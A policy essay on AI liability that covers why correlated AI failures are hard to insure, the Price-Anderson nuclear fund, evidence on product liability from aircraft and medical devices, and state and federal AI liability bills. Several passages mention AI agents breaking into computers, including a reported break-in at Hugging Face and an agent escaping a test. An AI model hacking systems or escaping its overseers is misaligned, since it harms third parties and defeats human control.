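Insurers can usually predict their total claims because accidents are mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year. It expects 100 claims, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, it will almost certainly have fewer than 140.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses rely on the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once. The expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer will face either no claims or $10 billion of them. It needs to have $10 billion available instead of about $140 million. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to add $500 million to its premiums. The customers would then pay $600 million to cover $100 million of expected harm, so compulsory insurance could stop projects that were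 worth doing.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon made the same distinction in comments to the Financial Times, which AI Central relayed. He said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but can't price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

Insurers also lack past claims from which to estimate the risk. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 billion accident each year would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without one. If the annual chance were 1 in 10,000, the chance of going ten years without one would be 99.9%. Ten years without an accident would therefore do little to show an insurer which estimate is right, even though the expected annual cost is $100 million in the first case and $1 million in the second. AI companies also replace their models long before ten years have passed. Insurers would have to rely on evaluations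 and expert judgment, as a regulator would.

### Insurance depends on liability

Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance does little without liability, because an insurer pays only what its customer owes. If developers don't expect courts to hold them liable, they have no reason to buy insurance, and requiring them to buy it won't make the price reflect the danger. Weil and Arnold were commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which had suggested that encouraging insurance might make companies consider public safety.

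For example, if a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million. If victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and bases the premium on that amount. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but lower the insurer's expected payments by only $5 million. Victims might recover so little because the law has gaps, because a safe harbor or federal preemption blocks their claims, or because few of them sue.

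This argument is convincing, and it weakens the case for relying on insurers to police AI under current negligence law. If Weil is right that victims would often lose negligence suits, insurance against those suits would be cheap and insurers would have little reason to inspect anything.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Ball suggested collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, which Congress created through the Price-Anderson Act. The act's cap on plant owners' liability helped encourage private investment in nuclear power, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

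The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes two main layers of cover. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, which the American Nuclear Society says was $450 million until January 2024. If an accident costs more, every large reactor in the country contributes equally, whoever caused the accident. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* adds a possible surcharge of 5%. With 95 reactors, the amounts are:

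| Source of money | Most it would pay |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Industry payments of about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge of about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Total | About $16.3 billion |

If this money runs out, Congress has to decide whether to provide more relief. The plant's owner owes nothing further.

Private insurance under this system is cheap. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500 million of cover. At that price, the insurers must think the chance of paying the full amount in any year is below about 1 in 450.

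The cap greatly weakens deterrence. Suppose a precaution at a plant with one reactor would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, preventing $100 million of expected harm. The plant's insurer would save $500,000, which it might pass on through a lower premium, and the owner's expected contribution to the industry fund would fall by about $166,000. The owners of the other 94 reactors would save about $15.6 million between them. The remaining benefit, about $84 million, would go to victims, or to taxpayers if Congress chose to help victims. The owner has other reasons to be careful, including federal safety rules and the possible loss of its plant, but its liability gives it very little incentive.

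Free-market writers have called the cap a subsidy because it gives the owner free protection against liability for harm above the limit. If owners had to pay for the whole risk, some plants might never have been profitable enough to build, so these writers treat the investment that the act encouraged as evidence against it.

Weil accepts that the arrangement makes more sense as a way to compensate victims. A utility with $5 billion could not pay for a $100 billion accident, with or without a cap. The industry fund gives victims about three times as much as the utility owns. Haykel describes no-fault funds for AI that would also aim to compensate victims quickly, without requiring them to prove who was to blame. Such a fund could be worth having even if it did little to prevent accidents.

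Shared payments could also encourage AI developers to monitor each other, since each would pay for the others' mistakes. But only a few companies build the most advanced models. If five of them had to match the nuclear industry's fund, each would owe more than $3 billion, possibly just as a disaster was driving away their customers and investors. Congress could create a fund without capping liability, so that the developer responsible still owed whatever the fund didn't cover. Weil's objection to Price-Anderson would not apply to such a fund.

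Some people in the AI and insurance industries want the federal government to cover the largest losses, according to Hindustan Times. Federal coverage would make more money available to victims, but it would repeat the subsidy in Price-Anderson unless the government charged each developer for its own risk.

### A market or a permit

Whether compulsory insurance is a free-market policy depends mostly on how much cover the law requires. Drivers must have insurance to use the road, but few people think of that insurance as government permission to drive, because many companies sell it at a predictable price. An AI developer required to carry $50 million of cover would be in a similar position, since insurers would compete to judge its models. But a policy that small would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

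If a $10 billion requirement applied in today's market, hardly any developer could buy that much AI cover, so only those rich enough to set aside their own money could release a model. Anthropic might manage it, since CBS News reports that investors are expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion, but a startup would not. Weil and colleagues hope insurance will help smaller companies survive under strict liability, but that depends on insurers being willing to cover them.

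An insurer loses money if it refuses a safe customer or accepts a dangerous one, so free-market readers might still prefer insurers to officials. But insurers are not fully independent of each other or of government. Many use the same Verisk forms, which AIG says it adopts automatically, and state regulators approve the exclusions. If most insurers used the same wording to refuse the same models, a developer would have little more choice than it would with a single agency, and might have no right to appeal.

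Lawmakers could start by requiring only as much coverage as insurers can provide, then raise the amount as the market grows. Compulsory insurance would then work more like a market than a permit system, but the largest risks would be almost entirely uninsured for the first few years.

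## What liability has done to safety and innovation in other industries

Strict liability and compulsory insurance would raise AI developers' costs, and supporters hope this would make them take more care. Free-market critics expect much of the money to go to lawyers, and expect companies to abandon useful products. Makers of aircraft, cars, drugs and medical devices have faced lawsuits for decades, so economists have been able to check some of these claims.

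### How much of the money reaches victims

The R Street Institute names no source for its claims that tort costs grew by 7% a year and that lawyers and overhead take 70 to 80 cents of every dollar. The growth rate is at least plausible, since the economist W. Kip Viscusi reports that the cost of general liability insurance rose from $6.4 billion in 1980 to $22 billion in 2001, or about 6% a year.

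The overhead figure looks too high. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, collected earlier estimates of how much victims keep of each dollar that defendants or their insurers pay:

| Kind of lawsuit | Year of estimate | Victims' share |
|---|---|---|
| All torts | 1986 | 46 to 47 cents |
| All torts | 2003 | 46 cents |
| Torts in Texas | 2007 | 57 cents |
| Medical malpractice | 2000 | 40 cents |
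| Asbestos | 1983 | 37 cents |
| Asbestos | 2005 | 42 cents |

On these figures, overhead takes 43 to 63 cents of each dollar. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the estimates leave out insurers' administrative costs, the litigants' time and the cost of running the courts. In the 2003 estimate, victims received 22 cents for economic losses and 24 cents for everything else, so R Street's range would match it only if payments for pain and suffering counted as overhead. The estimates are also old, and the share may have changed.

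The Chamber of Commerce's institute estimated that the tort system cost $443 billion in 2020. Victims would get about $204 billion of that at 46 cents on the dollar, but only $89 billion to $133 billion on R Street's figures.

Even at the lower estimates, overhead is a serious objection to tort law, because legal work uses up time and talent while compensation only moves money from a company to a victim. If victims of AI accidents received $50 million and the lawsuits cost another $50 million, liability would have to prevent at least $50 million of harm to justify that cost, unless society values the compensation itself. Polinsky and Shavell think the compensation often has little value because many victims already have insurance. Most of the case for liability therefore depends on whether it prevents accidents.

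### Whether products became safer

Product liability suits increased greatly in the 1970s and 1980s. George Priest, the Yale professor whom R Street quotes, looked for an effect on American accident rates in those decades and found none. His data covered broad categories of accidents, including many unrelated to defective products, so he could have missed a small improvement.

Studies of single industries, which Polinsky and Shavell also review, found much the same. Manufacturers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The fatal accident rate had been falling for years before that and fell more slowly afterward. John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on car deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five safety problems, including the exploding fuel tanks of the Ford Pinto. He concluded that worried customers and regulators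 would eventually have forced each improvement without lawsuits, though lawsuits sometimes hastened it, partly through bad publicity.

Vaccines are the strongest example against liability. Suits over the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in the late 1970s to 217 in the mid-1980s. The vaccine stayed the same, but liability raised its price twentyfold, and more than a million fewer preschool children received it. The lawsuits cost about five dollars for every dollar that victims received, so R Street's figure for overhead is, if anything, too low here.

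Liability can make people less safe if it raises the price of a safer product. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, blame liability costs for a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft. Pilots kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some bought homebuilt planes, which are more dangerous. Manufacturers also told Congress that lawsuits had caused the fall in sales, but they had an interest in saying so.

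*Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi's 2012 review for the Cato Institute, cites a broader study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd. They compared states that limited tort suits between 1981 and 2000 with states that didn't, and found that the limits were associated with 24,000 fewer non-traffic accidental deaths. One explanation is that cheaper medicines and safety equipment reached more people. But the states that limited lawsuits may have differed from the others in many other ways, so the estimate is uncertain.

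These findings apply most directly to AI products that replace something more dangerous. R Street says self-driving cars are about ten times safer than human drivers. If that is right, liability that made them much more expensive could lead to more deaths, as it may have done with new planes. Weil makes an exception for self-driving cars for this reason. An AI agent that sends fraudulent emails doesn't replace anything more dangerous, so the argument doesn't justify protecting its developer from liability.

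### Small aircraft after 1994

In 1994, Congress barred product liability suits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. The bar immediately applied to about two-thirds of the fleet. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a high of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001, and companies that had stopped making small planes started again.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the change to study the planes' owners and pilots. They drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from federal records covering more than 210,000 between 1982 and 2003. They compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the law, and adjusted for each plane's model, age and year of manufacture.

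When a plane lost its coverage, its annual chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from 0.74% to 0.66%. A second comparison, of planes that turned 18 after the law had passed, gave almost the same result. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if Congress had acted in 1987, the effect disappeared, which suggests that it was not simply due to the planes' age. The published version of the paper put the reduction at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

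Owners and pilots must have caused this improvement, because the manufacturers had designed and sold the planes many years earlier. Owners and pilots retired more of their planes, flew much less at night, and became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Liability had created the same moral hazard as insurance, since people who can sue after an accident have less reason to avoid one.

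Free-market writers can fairly cite this as evidence that liability may weaken customers' care. But the study can't show whether liability makes manufacturers design safer planes, because it holds the design fixed. The law also left manufacturers liable for a new plane's first 18 years.

A business that uses an AI agent is like a pilot, because it decides what the agent may do and how closely to watch it. If the developer had to cover all of the business's losses, the business might supervise the agent less. Weil's plan mostly avoids this by leaving harm to users under negligence law. Strangers have little control over the risk, but the business might still become careless about them if the developer had to compensate them. The Rhode Island bill limits this problem by not shifting liability for foreseeable harm to the developer.

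### Medical devices and their suppliers

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have produced some of the best recent evidence on how liability affects innovation. Their 2019 paper, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Vitek's patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic for the implants and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Fearing such suits, other suppliers stopped selling to implant makers of every kind.

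Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, who could still buy materials abroad. The suppliers' own innovation didn't decline, because implants were a small part of their business. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year at least, without subtracting any injuries those devices might have caused.

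They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where harms are hard to predict and many companies are small enough to go bankrupt. Suppose a startup sells hospitals an AI assistant built on a large developer's model. If hospitals account for 1% of the developer's sales but most of its lawsuits, the developer may refuse to let anyone use the model in medicine. Like DuPont, it would be the obvious target for lawsuits because it is the richest company in the supply chain.

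Congress responded in 1998 by exempting suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. A similar exemption would make sense for a company that rents computers to AI developers. It would be harder to justify for the model's developer, because the model's behavior often causes the injury.

A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2024), followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and matched major lawsuits with the companies' applications to the Food and Drug Administration for new products. While a lawsuit was active, about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to introduce a new product of the kind at issue. Competitors selling that kind of device also applied less often, but their drop was smaller.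 Applications for other kinds of device didn't fall, and neither did patenting. After the lawsuits ended, the rate of new products returned to its earlier level.

Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer, with fewer reports of deaths and injuries. The study, which Galasso and Luo summarized in a Cato Institute publication, supports liability more than R Street's account of it suggests. But it covers only large companies, and a startup with only one product might not survive seven years of litigation.

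A delay of seven years would also be much worse in AI, where companies replace their models several times in that period. Defendants sometimes put off redesigning a product because the victims' lawyers could use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. An AI developer that delayed a safety fix for this reason would leave people exposed to the fault. Strict liability should reduce the problem, since victims would not have to prove a defect.

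Lawsuits also depended on what the public could find out. The FDA kept injury reports for some devices in an unpublished database, and this substantially affected how often patients sued. Requiring AI companies to report accidents could therefore make liability work better.

A single state may have trouble getting these benefits. Seabury et al. (2014) point out that a national manufacturer may not redesign its product just because one state has raised its liability. If the state shifts liability from local businesses to the manufacturer, the local businesses may become less careful, and safety could get worse. An AI developer facing a strict liability law only in Rhode Island might likewise pay the occasional award and change nothing.

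### Customers, strangers and rare disasters

Almost all of this evidence concerns people hurt by products they bought or used. Polinsky and Shavell explain the disappointing safety results by saying that customers and regulators had already made these products safer, so lawsuits could add little. Pilots, for example, want to know whether a plane is likely to crash, and the Federal Aviation Administration inspects its design.

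Customers can't provide this protection for strangers. Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when strangers are harmed, such as fishermen after an oil spill or homeowners near an exploding chemical plant. They rely on economic reasoning rather than a study of accident rates, but the reasoning is good, and it applies to people whose identities an AI agent steals. AI models also face nothing like the approval process for a new aircraft or drug, so liability may do more to make them safe. The lack of a measurable effect on planes and cars is therefore weak evidence against strict liability for harm to strangers.

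The encouraging results for medical devices are also weak evidence that liability would prevent a catastrophe. Helland and Tabarrok could detect an 11% change because small planes crash often, with 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone. AI catastrophes would be too rare for researchers to detect a similar change. After ten years without one, researchers would know as little about whether liability had worked as an insurer would know about the risk. Nuclear disasters are also rare, but the industry's liability cap and strict federal rules make it hard to isolate the effect of lawsuits.

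Most of the medical device companies that became safer could afford to pay damages. The implant maker Vitek could not, and after it went bankrupt, plaintiffs sued its suppliers, which had much less control over the implants. An AI developer facing a trillion-dollar claim would be in Vitek's position, and perhaps no supplier would be rich enough to pay the rest.

The evidence on costs probably applies to AI more directly, because the same courts and many of the same lawyers would handle the cases. Strict liability might make claims by strangers cheaper, but not claims for the punitive damages that Weil proposes.

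### How much liability is too much

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Michael Moore report that among large American manufacturers in the 1980s, companies with higher liability costs spent more on research, up to a point. At the average level of liability costs in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. At very high levels, it reduced that spending.

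Supporters and critics of liability can both cite this result. Galasso and Luo treat it as evidence that liability encourages innovation on average. Their 2017 study similarly found that medical device patents fell significantly in states that reduced doctors' liability. Viscusi's later review puts more weight on the companies with very high liability costs. He also admits that cause and effect are hard to separate. Companies with more new products tend to have higher liability costs, so research may lead to lawsuits as well as result from them. More research also doesn't necessarily make products safer.

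Drug companies give some idea of what "very high" liability might mean. *A Statistical Profile of Pharmaceutical Industry Liability, 1976-1989* (Viscusi, Moore and Albright, 1994) found that federal court awards against these companies peaked at 0.05% of sales in 1986, ten times the rate for other manufacturers. The figure excludes state court awards, legal fees and settlements, which resolved most claims. For some products, legal costs took a much larger share of sales. G.D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year defending a contraceptive device, about 14% of the device's $11 million in annual sales, and stopped selling it even though it had won. Merrell Dow had not lost any cases when it withdrew a drug for morning sickness, but its legal expenses had nearly equaled the drug's annual sales.

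Two withdrawn products are too few to establish a threshold, but they suggest how to judge an AI proposal. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual sales and a 5% chance each year of a near miss. If a near miss would bring the $2 billion award from Weil's clinical trial example, the expected cost is $100 million a year, or 0.5% of sales, which seems unlikely to stop a large company from developing new models. If it would bring the $81 billion award from his extinction example, the expected cost is about $4 billion a year, or 20% of sales, and the developer might well abandon the product. Weil would want that outcome if the estimate of the danger were right, but if the jury had overestimated the danger a hundredfold, society would lose a valuable product for very little gain in safety.

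Unpredictable awards make this worse, because a company can't tell which precautions will save it money. By 2008, Viscusi had counted 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million, including one of $145 billion against cigarette companies. He thinks such awards have little to do with any sensible principle of deterrence. American juries set them without a formula like Weil's, so they don't show that his would fail.

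Judging by the record in other industries, free-market readers have little reason to fear strict liability for AI harms of ordinary size, as long as awards roughly match the harm and the developer is large. They have more reason to worry about its effects on startups and on suppliers who earn little from a risky product, and about unpredictable punitive damages.

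## What lawmakers have done with liability proposals

In the Rhode Island Senate, nine Democrats and no Republicans sponsored the bill that Weil helped design, according to LegiScan's *RI S0358* (2025). Some Republicans in Congress want to make AI developers easier to sue, but they talk mostly about protecting children and holding large technology companies accountable. One Republican senator would instead protect developers from some lawsuits.

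| Bill | Main sponsors | Effect on developers' liability | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Scott Wiener (D) | Wider | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | Victoria Gu (D) | Wider | Held in committee, March 2025 |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Lauren Carson (D) | Mostly wider | In committee, March 2026 |
| RISE Act | Cynthia Lummis (R) | Narrower | Introduced, 2025 |
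| AI LEAD Act | Dick Durbin (D), Josh Hawley (R) | Wider | Introduced, September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Marsha Blackburn (R) | Wider | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | Wider | Pending, November 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Lori Trahan (D) | Wider | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

California's SB 1047 came closest to becoming law. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that didn't. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill combined liability with rules set in advance, so its passage through the legislature doesn't show whether legislators would accept liability as a substitute for such rules.

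### Strict liability in the states

Senator Gu said that the Rhode Island bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI" (What's Up Newp, 2025). She also argued on economic grounds that developers will take precautions if they have to pay for accidents.

The House version, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covers new models made by giving one of these a large amount of further training. However careful the developer was, it must pay for an injury to someone who was not using the model if two conditions are met. First, the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. Second, neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this or could reasonably have anticipated it. The bill presumes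 intent where a jury would infer it from a human's conduct, and it bars developers from arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

The bill also gives developers two defenses. One applies if the system met the standard of care for humans who do the same work. The other applies if the system merely failed to do its job well and a human who failed in the same way would not have committed a tort. For example, if a town uses a model to forecast floods and it misses one that a competent human forecaster would also have missed, homeowners could not hold the developer strictly liable. The bill's liability is therefore narrower than strict liability for blasting, which applies even when nobody has done anything wrong.

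The condition about users leaves a gap. As AI agents become known for breaking into computers, users will find it harder to claim they could not have anticipated a break-in. But a user could anticipate a small risk and still act reasonably. The victim would then have no negligence claim against the user and no strict liability claim against the developer. OpenAI was both developer and user when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Under this wording, if OpenAI could have anticipated the break-in, it would have avoided strict liability and Hugging Face would have had to prove negligence.

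A Senate committee recommended holding SB 358 for further study less than a month after its introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). Carson and three other representatives introduced a revised House bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), the following February. It would mostly close the gap in SB 358 by making the developer liable unless the user or a company that modified the system intended the harmful conduct or negligently caused it. It would protect users as well as strangers, and it drops the size threshold, so a startup that fine-tuned someone else's model would count as a developer.

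The revised bill reduces liability in one respect, though, because its two defenses would also defeat claims under existing law. If a developer carelessly skipped its safety tests, but the system then behaved as well as a careful human, a victim could not sue the developer for its own negligence. The defenses also refer to "covered models," a term the bill no longer defines.

Business groups opposed both versions. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) objected that a model's original developer often has little control over how other companies use it. Gilrein (2026), testifying for the technology trade group TechNet, said there is no established human standard of care for a model that can do almost anything. The bill partly addresses this objection by focusing on what the system was doing when it caused the injury. A court could compare a model that forecasts floods with human forecasters,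 but it would have much more trouble finding a human equivalent for a thousand agents working together.

The two Rhode Island bills include the part of Weil's plan that deals with ordinary accidents but omit the part that deals with catastrophes, since neither mentions punitive damages or insurance.

New Jersey's A5607 has gone further through a legislature but covers different victims. An Assembly committee approved it on October 19, 2026, and it moved to the Appropriations Committee. The bill would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had "exercised all reasonable care," according to Landes in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*. Weil, by contrast, would leave most harm to users under negligence law and use strict liability to protect third parties.

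The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for legislatures in July. The bill treats the developer of an advanced AI model as the model's manufacturer unless another company has altered it substantially and unforeseeably. It would also void contracts that shift the developer's liability to other businesses. Voiding these contracts conflicts with the free-market preference for letting companies allocate risk by contract, but it addresses a real problem. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes new terms from a major AI provider that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

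### Republican sponsors in Congress

Hawley, a senator from Missouri, is a lead sponsor of two of the bills. He introduced one of them, the AI LEAD Act, with Durbin. In their press release, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), he said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and he wanted the same law to apply to "Big Tech's AI." The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, supported the bill in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* and cited Senate testimony from parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths.

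The bill would settle whether AI software is a product. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes strict liability as covering unreasonably dangerous defects that were present when the system was deployed. A plaintiff who claims defective design must usually prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible. Weil thinks this is impossible if nobody knows how to build a safe version. The bill drops this requirement if the design was manifestly unreasonable, but that helps the plaintiff only if a court is willing to condemn the design outright.

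Leake & Andersson say that the bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that promotes limited government in state legislatures. R Street and Reason, also free-market groups, still criticized the bill.

Its definition of a developer is also broad. It covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A business that only uses a system could ask to be dismissed from a lawsuit only if the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. Victims could therefore still sue that business if the developer went bankrupt. But the richest company in the supply chain could also become the main target, as DuPont did in lawsuits over jaw implants.

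The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. That could compensate more people, but it can't make developers more careful about systems that have already hurt someone.

Senator Blackburn of Tennessee combined similar liability with a great deal of regulation. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes her draft of nearly 300 pages, under which people could sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. They could recover for physical injuries, property damage, psychological anguish, and financial and reputational harm. Like the AI LEAD Act, the draft wouldn't require proof of a better design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable."

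An earlier version of Blackburn's proposal also dealt with catastrophes. According to Jones Walker's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), it would have required developers of the most capable systems to adopt plans for catastrophic risk, report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security and take part in a federal evaluation program. Blackburn therefore did not offer liability as a replacement for rules on the largest risks.

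Her March draft also addresses conservative complaints about technology companies. It would require audits for political bias and end Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what users post. According to PYMNTS, conservative critics think Section 230 lets platforms censor them. Libertarians generally consider it one of the best decisions Congress made about the internet.

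Hawley came closer to Weil's argument in the fall of 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wanted to hold AI companies to the principle "if you break it, you pay for it." He predicted that they would train their agents more carefully if they knew they would be liable. He did not base his case on an estimate of existential risk, saying he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He also opposed letting AI companies write their own regulations or exempting them from antitrust law. Free-market writers who worry about regulatory capture would agree with him about that.

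But Hawley's bill with Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, is narrower than his slogan. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. A company operating an agent would be liable if it knowingly ran one that recklessly caused damage or loss. Neither rule imposes strict liability, and a developer that took reasonable precautions would owe nothing.

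Still, the bill deals with the kind of near miss that worries Weil and Hanson. It builds on the federal computer crime law, which already counts the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in as a loss. Under that definition, Hugging Face would probably have enough loss to sue, even though Glock thought it had suffered no actual damages. Murphy also said that the heads of AI companies could go to prison, a remedy Shavell considered for companies that can't pay damages. The threat would deter managers less if they sincerely believed their safeguards were adequate.

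President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules, and other Republicans at Hawley's hearing put more weight on the benefits of AI. Hawley and Blackburn are the best evidence that Republicans will accept AI liability, but neither presents it as a reason to leave the industry otherwise unregulated.

The CLAIM Act, a draft from Massachusetts Democrat Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from AI agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It seems closer to Weil's concern for third parties. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate plan for "catastrophic" risks on the same day.

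### Bills that protect developers

A bill from Senator Lummis of Wyoming, as posted on Congress.wiki, would make AI developers immune from civil liability for errors that arise when doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use their products to serve clients. The immunity would override conflicting state law, but it would not cover fraud, knowing misrepresentation or uses outside professional work. To qualify, PYMNTS reports, a developer would have to publish key design specifications and a model card, which describes what a model can do and how it performs.

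If a radiologist relied on an AI system that missed a tumor, the patient could sue the radiologist but not the developer. This might be efficient when the professional can check the system's work and has enough insurance. It makes less sense for very large accidents. Suppose an engineer used an AI system to check a dam, and the dam collapsed because of an error in its calculations. People downstream might be able to sue only the engineer, who could pay for just a tiny part of the damage.

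The RISE Act would do little to protect a developer whose agent escaped from a test, because no professional would have been using the agent to serve a client. Like Ball's safe harbor, it would require something from developers in return for protection, in this case disclosure. Because of that requirement and its override of state tort law, the act is not a defense of the common law, though a free-market reader could see it as a way to put responsibility on the person who can prevent the error most cheaply.

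Two state bills also offered conditional protection from liability. OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. California's SB 813 originally offered developers protection from lawsuits if they met standards set by private certifiers. Newsom signed a version in September 2026, but it is not clear that any of that protection survived.

### What preemption would do to tort claims

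Congress could also narrow liability by blocking state AI laws. In 2025, House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on many such laws in a budget bill. It would have stopped states from imposing "legal impediments" on AI, which PYMNTS reports included rules on liability. The moratorium would likely have covered a new strict liability statute like Rhode Island's. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill.

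That December, President Trump instead issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. Mondaq's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) said an executive order probably could not override state laws on its own, and state legislatures kept introducing AI bills.

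Later proposals have been more careful. In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that for three years the draft would block state laws on how developers build AI models. It would leave in place state rules on how people use AI, and general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

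An ordinary negligence suit would probably survive this, because negligence law applies to everyone. A Rhode Island-style statute is harder to classify. It applies only to AI developers and is meant to change how they build their systems, but it doesn't specify how, and it requires payment only after an injury. A court could reasonably decide either way, so Congress would need to say clearly whether states may adopt strict liability for AI.

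Two of the bills that widen liability would leave more state law in place. The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and Blackburn's draft would let states give people greater protection than it does.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October 2026. It would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Those categories don't include tort law. The bill would also let a federal judge suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Free-market supporters of liability also want courts to have an important role, but under the bill the judge would act before anyone was hurt and at the government's request.

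### Rules for catastrophes, lawsuits for other harms

No American legislature appears to have enacted strict liability or enlarged punitive damages for catastrophic AI harm. Most of the state liability bills that Mondaq described in 2026 concerned more familiar problems, such as sexual deepfakes, AI companions, pricing and health care. Where punitive damages appear, they serve their traditional purpose of punishing deliberate misconduct rather than a developer's honest mistake. A New York bill, for example, would let victims seek them from people who share sexual deepfakes to harass someone.

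Legislators mostly deal with catastrophes by writing rules. The Trahan-Obernolte draft defined catastrophic risk by almost the same numbers as Anthropic's bill. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A developer that failed to comply could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for one violation that lasted a year. The penalty could apply even if nobody had been hurt and, unlike Weil's punitive damages, wouldn't depend on a near miss.

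*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The question was about regulation in general, so it doesn't show whether those Republicans would prefer lawsuits to a regulatory agency, or whether they would oppose exempting AI companies from liability.

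Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that they planned to propose both independent testing for advanced systems and liability for companies. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, similarly called for combining liability rules with mandatory incident reports and government power to halt catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

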